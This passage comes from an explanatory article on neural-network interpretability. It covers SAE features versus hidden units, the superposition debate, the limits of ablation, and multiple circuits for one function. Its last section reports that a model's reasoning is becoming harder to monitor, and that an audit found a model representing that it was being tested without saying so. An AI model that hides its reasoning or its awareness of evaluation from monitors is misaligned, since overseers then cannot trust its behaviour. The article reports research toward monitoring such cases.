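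Another concern is that SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations rather than to capture the model's computation, as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Even with perfect features, two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection that does nothing useful, because all connections between layers pass through the narrow residual stream, according to Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

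In the grammar task, SAE features had a modest advantage over hidden units when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients. The gap closed when they used RelP. They argue that researchers should compare any new kind of learned feature with hidden units. They also note that many earlier comparisons used the block's output, where single coordinates are arbitrary.

### The argument reopens

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the evidence for superposition has been misread. The paper describes preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat the positive and negative sides of each unit separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of units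 interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer architectures, and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak responses are included.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

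Part of the disagreement comes from judging a unit by what activates it instead of by what it adds to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, and the automatic description of them omits the name. Shone and Dunlap read what a unit adds with the Jacobian lens, a linear map that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Units added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

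Superposition may still exist elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not in the hidden units. Her reasons include the stream's greater need for compression and the excessive interference that superposition everywhere would cause. On this view, hidden units can be fairly clean while the stream's coordinates are heavily mixed, which would be consistent with the grammar result.

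Arora and colleagues repeated the grammar test in two Gemma 2 models. Circuits were again about 100 times smaller in the hidden units of the 2-billion-parameter model, and they were also much smaller in those of the 9-billion-parameter model. Results were similar when they chose the units without partner sentences. In Llama, they also traced circuits for addition, antonyms in several languages and guesses about the user. They did not test the largest current models, and all their circuits were for short prompts.

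Predicting ordinary text takes far more units than the grammar task. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes hidden units as sparse and predictable. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested a model that sends each token to a few of many small feedforward blocks. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 units in each layer's chosen blocks raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

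inneratom-ai then applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms, while the amount a person would have to read for each token increases.

### What ablation can show

A probe shows that a property can be computed from a set of units. Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on those units. For example, a probe can read x1 perfectly from the spare unit added to the XOR network earlier, but ablating that unit doesn't change the network's output.

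Researchers can test a set of units by removing it and by keeping it while removing other units, as with the two scores for the grammar circuit. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* applies both tests to six units behind the article "an". Removing them changed the model's next-token probabilities greatly, with a median Kullback-Leibler divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Keeping those six and four always-active units, while removing every other MLP unit in the same six layers, gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

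The four always-active units show a limitation of mean ablation. If a unit has the same value on every input, replacing that value with its mean changes nothing, even if the model fails without the unit. Setting the unit to zero would reveal its role, but zero may be a value it never takes.

Replacing a unit's value with its average can also create hidden vectors that no input produces. In the XOR network, the average of h2 over the four binary inputs is 0.25. Fixing h2 at this value gives the hidden vectors (0, 0.25), (1, 0.25) and (2, 0.25), with outputs of -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The second vector occurs for two of the four inputs. No input produces any of these vectors in the original network, because h2 = 0.25 requires h1 = 1.25. A bad output after ablation can therefore mean that the unit carried needed information, or only that the later layers received an unfamiliar vector. Multiplying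 units by -4, as in the Dallas experiment, carries the same risk. Arora and colleagues partly address this risk for the grammar task. When they chose the units without partner sentences, they got the same overall results with averages and with zeros.

### Many circuits for one function

Even when a circuit works perfectly, others may work just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit. They tested each one by deleting all the units and connections outside it, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time.

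They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. The first section's XOR network shows how a unit can have more than one reading. Its first unit, h1, takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. A reading counts only if the rest of the circuit is consistent with it. The AND reading fails this test because the output unit would then receive the same inputs for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which require different outputs. In the larger network, an average of 536 readings per circuit passed, for a total of 45,543.

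Starting from an algorithm did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues used swaps between inputs, as in causal abstraction, to test two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

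These counts are high partly because the test was lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself, so adding a harmless connection to a working circuit could create another that counted separately. Requiring the rest of the network to fail without the circuit would exclude many of them. The 200 units in Llama meet that stricter condition, so any other set of units that can perform the task would probably have to overlap with them. But the condition does not settle how to interpret the units, and nobody can check every alternative in a model of that size.

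Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can help predict or control a network even if others work equally well. But if several incompatible algorithms pass the same tests, passing them is not enough to establish which one the network uses.

### Hidden activations in the laboratories

Laboratories have recently put more weight on usefulness. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely by splitting the model into interpretable parts. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

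One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read hidden activations could catch problems that never appear in the text, and Lindsey thinks improving, testing and deploying them is increasingly urgent. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, where the cause may depend on what the model represented when it acted.

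Some newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a residual-stream vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The method uses the whole vector, so it does not need a privileged basis. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a description is true, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

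Single units are also useful in some of this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that units chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the units' output vectors to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.
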